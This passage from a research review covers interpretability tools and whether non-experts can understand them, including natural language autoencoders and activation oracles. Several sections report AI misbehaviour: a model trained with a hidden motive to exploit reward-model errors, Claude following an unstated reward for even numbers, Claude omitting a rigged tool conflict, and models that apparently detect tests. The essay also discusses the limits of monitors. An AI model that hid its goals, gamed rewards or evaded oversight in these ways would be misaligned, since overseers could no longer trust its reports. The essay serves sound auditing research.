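PatchLens users needed very little vocabulary beyond "token" and the idea that the model predicts the next one. This is good evidence that people can start experimenting with a large model's internal states without most of the field's terms, but they may still need experts, because the lesson supplied nearly everything else.

It had nine units with 18 prompts, and the researchers had tested every prompt to make sure it produced a readable result. Each unit gave users a hypothesis and an interpretation before they ran the experiment. Users who got stuck could ask for hints, the last of which loaded a working set-up. Other panels explained what a cell contains and what each technique can't show.

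The workshop had shown why people needed this help. The logit lens works best when the prompt has a single predictable next token, so a prompt that ends with a complete sentence may produce only punctuation. An extra space at the end can also change the result. If a patch has no effect, a beginner can't tell whether that result is real or comes from a bad prompt or a broken tool. One participant in the trial spent a long time on patching and said, "I don't think I got it to work".

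The lesson also influenced the prompts that people wrote. One unit showed that the model has access only to what is in the prompt. Its example prompt referred to an earlier mention of a favourite colour, then ended with "My favorite color is" for the model to complete. Three people wrote their own versions, including one about a favourite kind of pet and one about their mother's name. Fourteen people invented arithmetic patterns after seeing one. Another unit had used examples with wrong sums to make the model continue a false pattern, and one person did the same with words, writing "Cats are made up of small mice. Dogs are made up of small".

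Lincroft and colleagues say that users came to choose their own subject matter but still took the form of their questions from the lesson. This independence is useful, because a person who has learned to vary the examples could discover that a "coffee" feature responds to "coffin". However, they might never think to ask whether the feature affects the model's answers unless an expert had shown them that kind of question too.

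### Machine-written explanations of circuits

A tool could also have a language model explain each result. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that does this for OLMo 2, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. One page highlights the input words that most influenced the output. Another compares the prompt's activation with average activations for various kinds of task, such as naming capitals or translating. A third traces a circuit through features, much as the Dallas graph does. On every page, a second model that can read images uses the chart and a summary of the data to write an explanation in ordinary language.

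Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Most were new to language models or had some experience with them. Novices averaged 0.95, intermediate users 0.98 and experts 1.00, where 1 means every answer was correct. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which is not significant (*p* = .23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the explanations reduced barriers for people with less experience.

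The scores are too high to support that conclusion. With nine questions in total, a score of 0.95 means that novices got about 0.45 questions wrong on average. If nearly everyone answers everything correctly, the test can't detect differences in understanding, however large they are (a ceiling effect).

The correlation is also very uncertain. For 18 people, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of

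tanh(artanh 0.30 ± 1.96 ÷ √15) ≈ −0.2 to 0.7

so the result is compatible with no relationship and with a strong one.

The study doesn't report a group that used the charts without the explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped. The students may have been able to read the answers off the charts, or the questions may have been easy. Users also often relied on a facilitator for context, and many found the main circuit graph overwhelming. Computer science students are probably better prepared to use these tools than most adults, even if they have never studied language models.

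High scores would also not show that the explanations were true. ELIA checks its explanations by splitting them into claims and comparing each with the data. For circuits, 297 of 308 claims passed. The check works well for claims such as which layer had the highest activation, but the model that wrote the explanation also judges the vaguer ones. In one published example, it approved the claim that "high activation levels suggest a strong confidence in the model's output" because late layers generally combine information to finalise the output. That general belief about language models is not evidence that this one was confident.

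The same model also wrote the features' labels, such as "identifying country-related terms", from the tokens that most activated them. When an explanation says that a feature for country-related terms was active, the check looks for a matching label. A faithful summary of a wrong label would therefore pass the check, and a student who understood the summary could still be mistaken about the circuit.

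### Practitioners with a slider

People who work in machine learning don't always understand these tools either. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they used a new version of SemanticLens to investigate errors by the image-and-text model CLIP. In one task, words written across a picture misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the model's prediction towards a lower-status job.

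The participants first saw a ranked list of the SAE features that contributed to each prediction, with descriptions and example images. Then they received a slider for changing a feature's activation:

new activation = old activation × (1 + *m*)

Setting *m* to −1 switches the feature off, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 1 doubles it. Everyone corrected both kinds of error. As Labarta and colleagues acknowledge, this is another ceiling effect, and the tasks were easy because the writing and the change of gender were visible in the pictures.

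Seven of the eight participants valued the example images, while four found the written descriptions of the features confusing. In this small group, even people with technical training often preferred the images to the descriptions.

Only one participant correctly understood the slider, which changes an activation during a single run without changing the model itself. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and another thought it fine-tuned the model, which means training it further. The PatchLens question about film reviews was meant to test a similar distinction. Some participants may have been speaking loosely, but they certainly knew the word "weights", and knowing the vocabulary was apparently not enough for them to understand what they were doing.

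A correct result doesn't guarantee understanding either. One participant fixed the error on the fourth attempt without noticing that the writing had caused it. The slider let this person find a working setting by trial and error.

Still, intervention gave people better reasons for their beliefs. Before they had the slider, the two participants who expressed strong trust in the explanations said the explanations seemed plausible and coherent. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. Five mentioned limits to their conclusions without being asked, including that the features might not be independent. Since the slider always came second, some of this change may have come from practice with the tool.

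### Confidence and over-reading

Lessons about AI can make people feel better informed without improving their answers. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) assigned 605 adults to one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity and the assumptions built into datasets. For each topic, some people used an interactive lesson, some read the same material as a PDF, and some received no lesson. The language-model lesson let people hide a word in a sentence and see what the model would put there, so it dealt with the model's outputs, not its internal states.

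People answered questions about realistic cases, such as a recruiting tool that ranked women lower, before and after the lessons. Across all topics, after adjusting for earlier scores, people who read the PDF scored 0.01 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 than people who took the interactive lesson, and people with no lesson scored 0.04 lower. Neither difference was significant. Given the standard error of about 0.03, the interactive lesson probably improved scores by no more than 0.10 over no lesson. The group without a lesson did significantly worse on questions about other topics, which is some evidence that the interactive lesson helped with those.

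On the language-model topic, some scores fell in all three groups. But people's ratings of their own AI literacy rose by 0.21 points out of 5 after the interactive lesson and by 0.15 after the PDF. Both increases were significant, but the 0.08 increase in the group without a lesson was not.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that scores fell because language models are less intuitive than fairness or diversity. Lincroft and colleagues suspect the cause was how the lesson represented the model. Neither explains why scores also fell among people who had no lesson. The simplest explanation is that the second set of questions was harder. If so, the lessons didn't make anyone worse at answering, but people still became more confident without their scores improving to match.

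Cho and colleagues similarly found that people who watched videos rated their understanding about as highly as Transformer Explainer users did, but scored significantly lower on the quiz. One viewer gave a rating of 4 out of 5 but admitted once the quiz began that they didn't remember the details.

The evidence of overconfidence among PatchLens users is weaker. Lincroft and colleagues converted each self-rating *x* to the scale of the test scores with

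(*x* − 1) ÷ 4

so that 1 becomes 0% and 5 becomes 100%. On this scale, PatchLens users rated themselves above their test accuracy on six of the nine learning objectives, and Transformer Explainer users on only one. But nobody knows whether a person who chooses 3 really expects to get half the questions right. The two groups also gave themselves almost the same ratings, so most of the contrast comes from their test scores. One of the largest gaps was on the objective that the "weights" question measured, where the test may have underestimated what PatchLens users knew.

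More direct evidence that people read too much into explanations comes from studies of older methods, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hendrik Schuff and colleagues in which readers systematically misinterpreted highlighted text, treating words as causes of a decision when the model had not relied on them. Technical training doesn't reliably prevent over-reading. Lincroft and colleagues also cite Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that machine-learning practitioners trusted interpretability tools too much and used the results for purposes the methods couldn't support.

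A warning may help if people see it at the right moment. PatchLens puts its explanations of what a technique can't show next to the results, because its team thought users wouldn't connect a separate warning with what they were looking at. The team admits that this version only partly succeeds. For example, nothing in the third grid indicates that "Paris" might not have appeared if the user had chosen another layer.

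It is also unclear whether learning how a model works makes people use it more wisely. Lincroft and colleagues describe conflicting results from other researchers. In one study, a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore more of the correct ones. In another, a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's answers.

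### Readers' notes on internal states

All these tools explain things to their users. Benabdallah (2026) argues in *Interpretative Interfaces* that explanations tend to close off questions and give authority to the system, and that people understand a complicated object better by handling it and recording their own interpretation. Benabdallah compares this to how readers of medieval manuscripts wrote comments and translations in the margins and between the lines.

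The proposed interface would let a non-expert pick a token and follow its activation through the layers as a path on a flat map, seeing how its position changes as the model processes the surrounding words. They could also compare several tokens and attach notes to particular points. Benabdallah is developing a prototype with GPT-2 and plans workshops with scientists, educators and artists, but has not yet published results from users.

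The PatchLens workshop gives some reason for optimism, since students without training noticed interesting things in intermediate layers. But they couldn't tell how far what they described applied, and a margin for notes wouldn't solve that. Drawing the map also involves many choices, because the software has to reduce the hundreds of numbers in each activation to two. A different method might draw a different path, so a reader could annotate a feature of the map that isn't in the model.

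Benabdallah recognises that no display is neutral and is designing alternatives, such as grids, layers of rock and constellations, so that readers can see how each one affects what they notice. A simple way to check a reader's notes would be to compare two displays of the same token. Another would be to mix in some paths from a network with random weights and see whether people annotate those just as confidently.

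### A study that would isolate framing

None of these studies can show which part of an expert's framing people need. PatchLens and Transformer Explainer differ in their displays, vocabulary, questions, models and subject matter. Lincroft and colleagues say that no condition in their trial isolated the properties of their design. They propose teaching people how the network is built before letting them intervene on it, to test whether the vocabulary they learn makes the results of intervening easier to interpret. That would help show the effect of vocabulary, but the extra lesson would also give people more time and practice.

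A more direct approach would be to show everyone the same findings and change only how experts present them:

| Part of the framing | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Display | heatmap | plain list with the same words and values |
| Vocabulary | label attached | no label |
| Question and limits | a sentence stating both | no such sentence |

Combining these choices gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, and researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of them. Everyone would then take the same plain-language test, in which they predict how the feature responds to new inputs and say what the evidence doesn't settle. ELIA's study has no baseline for how many questions people can answer from general knowledge, so a ninth group would take the test without seeing any findings.

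Some of the labels should be wrong in ways the researchers already know about. For example, Ronge and colleagues examined a feature that is labeled "references to coffee" but responds to the letters "coff". If the examples shown include "coffin", people who see no label may correctly predict that the feature will respond to "coffer". If people who see the label do worse, then it has misled them about the finding, even though it made the finding easier to read.

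The design is efficient, because half of the participants see each version of the display, half see a label, and half see the question and its limits, so everyone contributes to all three comparisons. The PatchLens trial offers a rough guide to the numbers. With 61 people, it could detect a difference of 2.2 questions, and the sample needed grows with the square of the precision. To detect a difference of one question on a similar test, researchers would need about

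61 × (2.2 ÷ 1)² ≈ 295 people

in the eight main groups together. Finding out whether two parts of the framing depend on each other, such as whether labels matter more to people who see a heatmap, would take about four times as many, or nearly 1,200. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel recruited more than 1,900 online workers to compare vision networks, so a study of this size is feasible.

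## Internal states translated into plain English

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that trained researchers have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. The post announced a tool meant to remove that need, which takes an activation and writes a few short paragraphs of English about it. ELIA's explanations are also in English, but the model that writes them works from charts and labels, while Anthropic's tool works from the activation itself. If the tool works as the announcement suggests, a non-expert could read its paragraphs instead of heatmaps, labels and lists of examples.

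### From activation to text and back

A **natural language autoencoder** (NLA) consists of two language models, both adapted from the model that researchers want to study. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the procedure:

1. The original model processes a text, and the researchers record its activation *h* at one token and one layer.
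2. The first adapted copy, the activation verbaliser, receives *h* in the place where it would normally receive a word's embedding. A fixed prompt asks it to describe *h*, and it writes four or five short passages.
3. The second adapted copy, the reconstructor, reads only this description and produces its own estimate of the activation, *r*.
4. Training adjusts both copies so that *r* comes closer to *h*.

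For one activation, the error is

error = (*h*₁ − *r*₁)² + (*h*₂ − *r*₂)² + (*h*₃ − *r*₃)² + …

and training reduces the average error over many activations. The researchers report the result as

score = 1 − average error of the NLA ÷ average error of always guessing the mean activation

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the score is 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

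The reconstructor can learn directly from its errors because the right answer is always known. The verbaliser has no correct description to copy, so it learns by trial and error, with training making descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely.

If a model can recover most of an activation from a description alone, the description must contain a lot of information about the activation. But this information could be in a code no person would understand, or mixed with false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective doesn't require descriptions to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

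### Claude's summaries as a starting point

In early experiments, some NLAs drifted into garbled text while their scores improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on texts written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers showed Claude pieces of text that broke off at a random point. They asked it to list the four or five most important features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, and to describe what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. They suggested kinds of features to consider, such as grammar, genre, tone and the direction of an argument, and required the last item to describe the final words. For a text about Korean history that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude noted that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed and that the text was a formal chronicle.

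The verbaliser then learned to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. This alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from moving far from the style it had learned, and its descriptions remained short paragraphs with headings, like Claude's summaries.

Experts frame an NLA's output too, but they do so before training instead of in text that accompanies the result. They decided what kinds of things a description should mention, and a reader who sees only the description can't see that choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

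An experiment by Zhang and Turner, described in Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), suggests that the summaries an NLA starts from matter a great deal. Zhang and Turner varied only these initial summaries for NLAs of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. An NLA that started from implausible summaries scored 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normal one. But a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. Training had hardly corrected the implausible claims, because the reconstructor could work with them nearly as well. Even in the normal NLA, the plausible share had fallen from 21% at the start of the main training. Nobody has checked how well the language model judges plausibility, so the gap between the two NLAs is more informative than either percentage.

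### What the descriptions revealed

Anthropic's researchers have used NLAs mainly to look for problems in new Claude models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one such case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected that the model had learned from faulty training data to guess a user's "real" native language. They used the descriptions to decide where to look, and found prompts in the training data that had been translated into English while their answers were still in the original language. This data supported their explanation independently of the NLA.

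They also tested descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then passed both versions of the description through the reconstructor. With *d* for the difference between the two reconstructions, they altered the model's activation to

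*h* + *α* × (length of *h*) × *d* ÷ (length of *d*)

where *α* sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

An edit that contains the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to say "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt (a set of background instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The effect is fragile, since small changes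 to the prompt affect the model's choice and the original behaviour did not seem to reappear on the public version of the model. But it is some evidence that the description captured something the model used.

In a larger test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model did things it had learned would exploit errors in the program that scored its answers, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

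### How often a model suspects a test

The figures most likely to reach the public concern whether Claude knows someone is testing it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, Anthropic's post reports that NLAs indicate such awareness on 26% of problems. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the figure is 16%, although Claude never said it suspected a test. In ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure is below 1%.

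To get these percentages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues selected 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description for each. Another model then judged whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. A single such description was enough for the whole response to count, so false alarms add up as they did in the scan of the dead salmon. If false alarms are independent and occur in one description in a thousand, the chance of at least one among 50 descriptions is 4.9%. If they occur in one in a hundred, it is 39.5%. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms are rare there, but the percentages still depend on how many tokens the researchers choose. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own words did, because the 50 tokens covered only a small part of a long response.

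Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons, and warn that a result of 20% doesn't mean the model believes 20% of the time that it is being tested. The post reports its 26% figure without that warning.

They also checked that the measure moved as expected. It was usually higher for tests than for real use, it rose and fell when they strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They object that this state could represent the artificial tone of the prompts or the format of a benchmark, either of which would produce the same three results. None of the checks can confirm that the state is a belief about being tested, as it was described.

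### Errors in plain sight

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just processed. The description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean history, an NLA named a historical source that the text didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the original texts. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Most false claims were still related to the text. The researchers therefore advise reading for themes, trusting repeated claims more than isolated ones, and confirming important findings by another method.

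They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, but the results varied too much for this to be a reliable test of whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined.

The advice about themes is sensible but takes practice to follow. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a calculation whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported their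 further claim that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool.

A less experienced reader could easily have seen the word "deception" and concluded that the model was lying. To avoid that conclusion, a reader has to know which tokens to compare and how much weight to give a single word, and the NLA was supposed to make that kind of interpretation unnecessary.

### Recognising an activation without explaining it

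Šekrst and Geld argue that the false statements come from what the training rewards, not from a fault that better training will remove. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the first part alone. In that case, the NLA would get the same score if the second part were missing or replaced with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class. They compare this to a witness whose description lets the police pick out a suspect but doesn't establish what the suspect did.

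They allow that the second part may affect the reconstruction, but argue that the score then depends on where it moves the estimate, not on whether it is true. The deletion experiment fits this view, since false claims related to the text helped the reconstructor more than unrelated ones. But the experiment only covered claims about the text, so it doesn't show how the reconstructor treats claims about what the model is doing.

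Experiments also suggest that a description can identify an activation without describing its contents well. Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, and Denamganaï reports that its descriptions were enough to identify the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple probes were better at classifying what the same activations contained. Chalnev concluded that the high figure mostly confirmed that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

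Denamganaï tested the gap directly on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each conversation, another model made small changes to the NLA's description so that one claim became false. In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor then turned each version into an activation, and the test selected the version whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation.

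- Against descriptions of other conversations, the original won all 320 comparisons.
- Against versions of itself with one false claim, it won 60.2%, where chance would give 50%.

The geometry explains why the second task is so hard. The reconstruction of an original description typically misses the real activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Angles like these combine roughly as the sides of a right-angled triangle do, so the new error is about

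√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

Denamganaï measured the same average increase in error, 0.06 degrees, for versions with one false claim. A light rewording that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much, so the score was more sensitive to the rewording than to a single false claim.

The descriptions seem to be ordinary English that is partly false. The evidence is against another possible explanation, that the verbaliser and the reconstructor share a secret code. When an outside model rewrote descriptions without changing their meaning, the typical damage was only 2.1% of the difference between one conversation's description and another's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly found that paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly.

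The 60.2% is uncertain, since it comes from 35 conversations and its 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%. Denamganaï also assumes that the original description is true, which NLA descriptions often aren't. If an edit replaces one false claim with another, there is nothing true to prefer. Suppose the original claim was true in only half of the comparisons and the reconstructor chose at random in the rest. Its success rate *a* where there was a true claim to find would then be given by

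0.5*a* + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.602

so *a* would be about 70%. The test may therefore make the reconstructor look worse at detecting false claims than it is.

Denamganaï treats the reconstructor as a generous stand-in for a person monitoring a model, because it compares each version with the real activation. But a person reading the description would choose "trademark" every time because the description contains that word. The experiment shows that a good reconstruction score gives the person little reason to trust the word.

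### The safeguards on offer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to suggest hypotheses, then test these with edited activations, attribution graphs or searches of the training data. They don't present reconstruction as proof that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld reply that such testing is hardest in the cases that matter most. Researchers can search for faulty translations, but if a model has a hidden goal that nobody planted, there may be no independent record to compare with the description.

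This is a serious objection to relying on a single alarming description, but it doesn't rule out testing. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest editing the part of a description that says what an activation does, just as the rabbit was changed to a mouse. If the edit leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score is no evidence for that part. If the reconstruction changes, researchers can make the corresponding change to the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

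Denamganaï proposes adding true and false versions of a description to the training so that the NLA learns to tell them apart. For claims about internal states, researchers could create the state themselves. For example, they could run the model on the same conversation twice and alter its activations in one run. The text is identical, so anyone who can use the descriptions to tell which run is which must be getting information from the activations.

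### Oracles that answer questions

An NLA decides for itself what to mention. An **activation oracle** is an activation verbaliser that answers a user's question about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples for which they already knew the right output. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how the oracle receives its input. At ten positions in its own prompt, it combines its internal state *q* with an activation *h* from the model under study:

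new *q* = *q* + (length of *q*) × *h* ÷ (length of *h*)

The oracle then answers the question as if it were part of an ordinary prompt.

Asking an oracle a question is probably the most natural way for an outsider to use such a tool, but the question itself can influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian could give a plausible guess without using the activation. An NLA that mentions Russian unprompted is stronger evidence. In their experiments, simple rewording of a question raised or lowered oracles' scores by as much as 10%, and the oracles' answers included invented details stated with confidence.

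Torrielli and colleagues studied whether an oracle's confidence predicts its accuracy. They used models trained to give hints about a secret word, one of 20, without ever writing it. Each oracle had to name the word from the model's activations alone, in 6,000 trials. In one version, the oracle wrote its answer freely. In another, the researchers calculated the probability it assigned to each of the 20 words and took the most probable as its answer.

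| Model behind the oracle | Correct when writing freely | Correct with the 20 words given | Usefulness of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 |

The last column is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the stated confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. For the Qwen3.6-27B oracle, stated confidence was higher on average when the answer was wrong. For the Gemma-2-9B oracle, it was 100% for practically every answer, though only 22% were correct. A reader who trusted the stated confidence would have been misled on all four oracles.

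There are better signs of confidence, but obtaining them takes some expertise. When the list of 20 words was given, the calculated probabilities separated right from wrong answers very well, scoring 0.92 or higher on the same scale. Without such a list, researchers can ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer appears. In one example, an oracle's stated confidence was 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer, but the correct one made up 75% of the repeated answers and the incorrect one 10%.

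The list of words helped so much partly because the oracles often gave generic answers such as "secret" or "password" when writing freely. Torrielli and colleagues cite a similar finding by Arya Jakkli and colleagues, who judged about half of the free answers on safety tasks too generic to check. But an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no list of 20 candidates, so someone has to supply the right concepts before the oracle can perform at its best.

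### Whether the text adds anything to the input

A description of an activation may only repeat what a reader could learn from the prompt. Denamganaï cites Audrey Anurin's finding that released NLAs largely summarise their input. Millicent Li and colleagues found that a person or program could solve existing tests of activation verbalisers from the conversation alone. They also found that verbalisers often report their own knowledge instead of that of the model under study.

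The second problem affects Anthropic's test with the hidden motive. The researchers trained the NLA on general text, but both of its parts began as copies of the model they were investigating. The verbaliser's weights therefore already contained some information about the scoring errors that the model had learned to exploit. When a description mentioned those errors, the information may have come from the activation, the verbaliser's weights, or both.

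The secret-word experiments gave the oracles fewer ways to find the answer without reading the activations. The oracles never saw the conversation and did not have the extra training that taught a model its word. Without the activations, an oracle could be right only one time in 20, and all four did much better.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the same kind of models to test NLAs. They gave identical text to a model with a secret word and to the original model, then had the NLA describe the difference:

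*d* = *h*(model with the secret) − *h*(original model)

Both models received the same text, so the text can't explain this difference. The NLA had been built for the original model, so it had no information about the secret either. It still recovered the word for most of the models, and the most informative activations came from before the user's prompt began.

Their experiments with analogies support the same conclusion. They took the activations for three words, added and subtracted them as in "king − man + woman", and gave the result to the NLA. No text had produced this activation, so the NLA could not have been summarising one. At the most informative position, 80–87% of the descriptions contained the expected fourth word, "queen" in this example, and almost none contained the subtracted word. For analogies where the third word alone never led to the fourth, the figure was still 77–82%.

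These results are good evidence that verbalisers can convey information that isn't in the input. However, the results mostly concern single words, and the researchers, who knew which word to look for, counted a success if it appeared anywhere in the description. Someone who didn't know the word would have to pick it out of several paragraphs in which other statements may be false.

### What readers can check

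None of these experiments tested people without technical training. The auditors in Anthropic's test were AI agents, Denamganaï used the reconstructor in place of a person, and Šekrst and Geld support their concern about policymakers and the public with argument but no data from readers. Yet Anthropic has helped put an NLA interface online, so people outside the field can already produce such descriptions for several open models.

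Research on people's explanations of their own choices gives some reason to doubt that careful reading would be enough. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, in which participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, and many participants then explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. A later analysis found few consistent differences in language between these explanations and genuine ones. The researchers could identify the false explanations only because they had recorded the original choices.

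For NLAs, Šekrst and Geld propose showing what identifies an activation separately from what it supposedly does, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until it is tested. They also want developers to publish how often the checkable claims are false, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims nobody can check. This would help because the claims are all equally easy to read but differ in how hard they are to check. Anyone with the prompt can see that it doesn't contain "Wearing my white jacket", but finding out whether the model was deciding to soften bad news requires an experiment.
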